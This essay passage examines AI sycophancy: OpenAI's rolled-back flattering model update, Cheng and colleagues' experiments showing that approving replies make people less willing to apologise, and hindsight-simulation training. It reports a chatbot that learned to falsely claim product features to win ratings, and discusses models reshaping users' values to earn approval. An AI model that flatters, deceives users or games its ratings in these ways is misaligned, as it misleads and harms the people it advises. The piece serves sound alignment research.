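Before release, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also had expert testers, experienced model designers who spend a lot of time talking to each new model. Some of them said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release.

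OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, despite its testers' unease. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching people use the new version, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The testers noticed something that didn't show up in the user trial, but this is limited evidence that they were better judges. They couldn't say what the fault was, and a tester who disliked every update would have been right about this one too. Goldman would want to see their track record, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

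OpenAI relied on the testers because they had absorbed its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. In Coyne's terms, they were extending the designers' judgement. So their unease was good evidence that the model had departed from what OpenAI wanted, but only indirect evidence that it would harm users.

Lay people also helped to correct the mistake, since OpenAI was watching user feedback when it changed its mind. The case may therefore show more about early and late verdicts than about experts and lay people. In its first account, OpenAI blamed the mistake on focusing too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account shows whether the people who liked the update in the trial came to dislike it.

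### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues measured some of the effects that OpenAI only described. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They tested eleven language models between March and August 2025, and the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

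They then ran experiments on how such answers affect the people who read them. The 2025 preprint reported two, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third. The three experiments had 2,405 participants in total, all in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the writer's actions. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

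Afterwards everyone rated how much they had been in the right, how good the replies were, and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The figures compare people who received approval with people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
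| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower | 9% higher |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower | 15% higher |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower | 9% higher |

People who received approval also trusted the model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but replies they attributed to an AI influenced them just as much.

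Many people didn't recognise the flattery. They called the approving and disapproving models "objective" or "fair" about equally often. Stanford (2026) suggests that neutral, academic language helped disguise the flattery. When one user asked whether he had been wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

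The experiments show clearly that people can prefer an answer that makes them less willing to apologise, but the evidence that the answer harmed them is weaker. The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from approval and how much from criticism. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody independent judged who was at fault. Some of these people may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the disapproving model misled them. The imagined conflicts provide better evidence of harm, because outsiders had already judged the writer to be in the wrong, but those participants were rating how willing they would be to make up with people they had never met.

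### Asking for the verdict after the consequences

If early ratings mislead developers, they could wait for later ones. But it would be slow, and sometimes cruel, to let people follow bad advice in order to find out how they feel about it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences instead. Their name for the method is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main example, a shop's chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. Training works as follows:

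1. A language model plays a customer who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution. It compares two conversations with the chatbot.
2. On the basis of each conversation, the simulated customer decides which television to buy, if any.
3. The simulation reveals whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. Only then does the simulated customer judge which conversation was better.
5. Developers train the chatbot on about 10,000 of these judgements, in the same way as they would train it on ordinary preferences.

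The point of step 3 is to stop the chatbot from earning approval by raising false hopes. Suppose that a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the conversation leaves him with a probability *b* that the television is suitable, he expects to gain

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1.

A chatbot that falsely claims the television has 8K resolution might raise *b* from 0.5 to 0.9, and so raise the buyer's expected gain from 0 to 0.8. If he rates the conversation now, the lie improves the chatbot's rating. But the lie doesn't change the television, so once he finds out what he has bought, his gain is −1 and the lie counts against the chatbot.

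In simulations, ordinary training raised customers' immediate satisfaction while their actual benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a small model on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

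| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Actual benefit was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a product that met the requirement, it was the lowest price at which the customer could have done so, divided by the price paid.

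The two chatbots were almost equally popular before people learned the outcome, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. But this case is unusually easy because the requirement was fixed before the conversation began and a single fact settled whether the customer had got what he wanted. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of events would need a more elaborate simulation. Simulating how a marriage will go if one partner takes a chatbot's advice is also much harder than simulating whether a television has 8K resolution.

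Some related work uses data from real users instead of simulated ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the feedback implicit in people's conversations with a model, so nobody has to provide separate ratings. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour at different times after an answer. Developers can then count each kind for or against the answer, which makes it easier to notice when a model is gaming one of them.

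Developers still have to decide which later behaviour counts as evidence that an answer helped. If a user comes back the next day with a similar question, the advice may have worked, or she may have stopped making decisions without the model. Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the model that flattered them, so a developer who counted every return as a success would be rewarding flattery again.

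### When the answer changes the person who judges it

Having users rate an answer after they have seen its consequences does not help if the answer has changed what they want. Suppose Marta has quarrelled with her brother about who should look after their mother. She wants to make up with him and asks a chatbot what to do. It replies that she has been patient for years and that he has taken advantage of her. She doesn't ring him. A year later they have stopped speaking. She no longer wants to make up with him, and she tells a friend it was the best advice she ever had.

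Perhaps her brother was exploiting her and she is better off without him, or perhaps the chatbot taught her to see him that way and she now judges the result by a standard she learned from its advice. Her rating would be the same in either case, which was also the problem with Leon's palate.

Let *U*(*o*, *v*) be how good an outcome *o* is by a person's standards *v*. Marta had standards *v*₀ before the conversation and has *v*₁ now. Liang and colleagues measure *U*(*o*, *v*₀), because their customers want the same television throughout. A developer who asks Marta for a rating after a year gets *U*(*o*, *v*₁). Training on ratings like hers rewards a model for improving *o*, but also for shifting *v*₁ to favour whatever happened. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same weakness, though it should catch flattery that users come to regret.

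Cheng's results provide evidence for this worry. Participants who received approval rated the replies higher, but the replies had already made them surer that they were right. The researchers measured both immediately after a single session, so we don't know whether the effect would last a year. Severe replies can be dangerous too. A severe chatbot might wrongly convince Marta that she was to blame, and she might later thank it for teaching her humility.

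### Outcomes, earlier standards and outside judges

Developers could check Marta's approval against outcomes that don't depend on her opinion, such as whether she and her brother are speaking or whether their mother has someone to look after her. A chatbot can't change these merely by changing how Marta feels about them. This check works best when people agree on what counts as a bad result. *Position* recounts a widely reported case in which a late-night chat grew over several days into an all-consuming story. The chatbot kept giving the user a sense of progress and urgency while his sleep and eating deteriorated. He might have rated every reply highly, but anyone who knew how little he was sleeping would have had reason to worry. Marta's silence towards her brother is harder to judge, because it could be a good result if he had been violent.

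Another check is to ask Marta before the conversation what she hopes to get out of it, and judge the chatbot by her answer. She wanted to be on good terms with her brother, so the advice failed by that standard. This check protects her from a chatbot that changes her aims to suit its advice, but it also counts against one that changes them for good reasons. A chatbot would fail it if someone asked for help winning an argument and learned that he owed his wife an apology.

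Marta's earlier self could instead say which ways of changing her mind she would accept. She might want to hear her brother's side or learn facts she has overlooked, but object to a chatbot that praises her until she agrees. Pavel's change of mind about Ilse would pass this test. The test takes more work than a rating because somebody has to look at how the chatbot persuaded her, but that is partly a question of fact. Cheng and colleagues found, for example, that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

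Outside experts could make such comparisons, with the advantage that the conversation hasn't changed their opinion of themselves. A family therapist who read Marta's conversation might notice that the chatbot had never asked what her brother would say. But the therapist would know only Marta's version of the quarrel, and would also need to know what the chatbot was for. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their reply to Meng's letter, Cheng and colleagues grant that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel, which is suitable if the AI is meant to be a neutral adviser. People close to the user might judge differently from strangers, and Cheng and colleagues leave open whether those people would side with the user more or less often.

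Even if these checks all indicate that the chatbot manipulated Marta, they can't settle whether she ought to make up with her brother. The therapist can report what usually happens to families after such quarrels, and what the chatbot left out. If Marta hears all this and still thinks she is better off without him, her opinion deserves more weight than it did before, because she now knows how she came to hold it. At the end of the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told participants that they had assigned the model its opinion in advance. Developers could ask people to rate the advice again at that point, to see how much of their approval remained.
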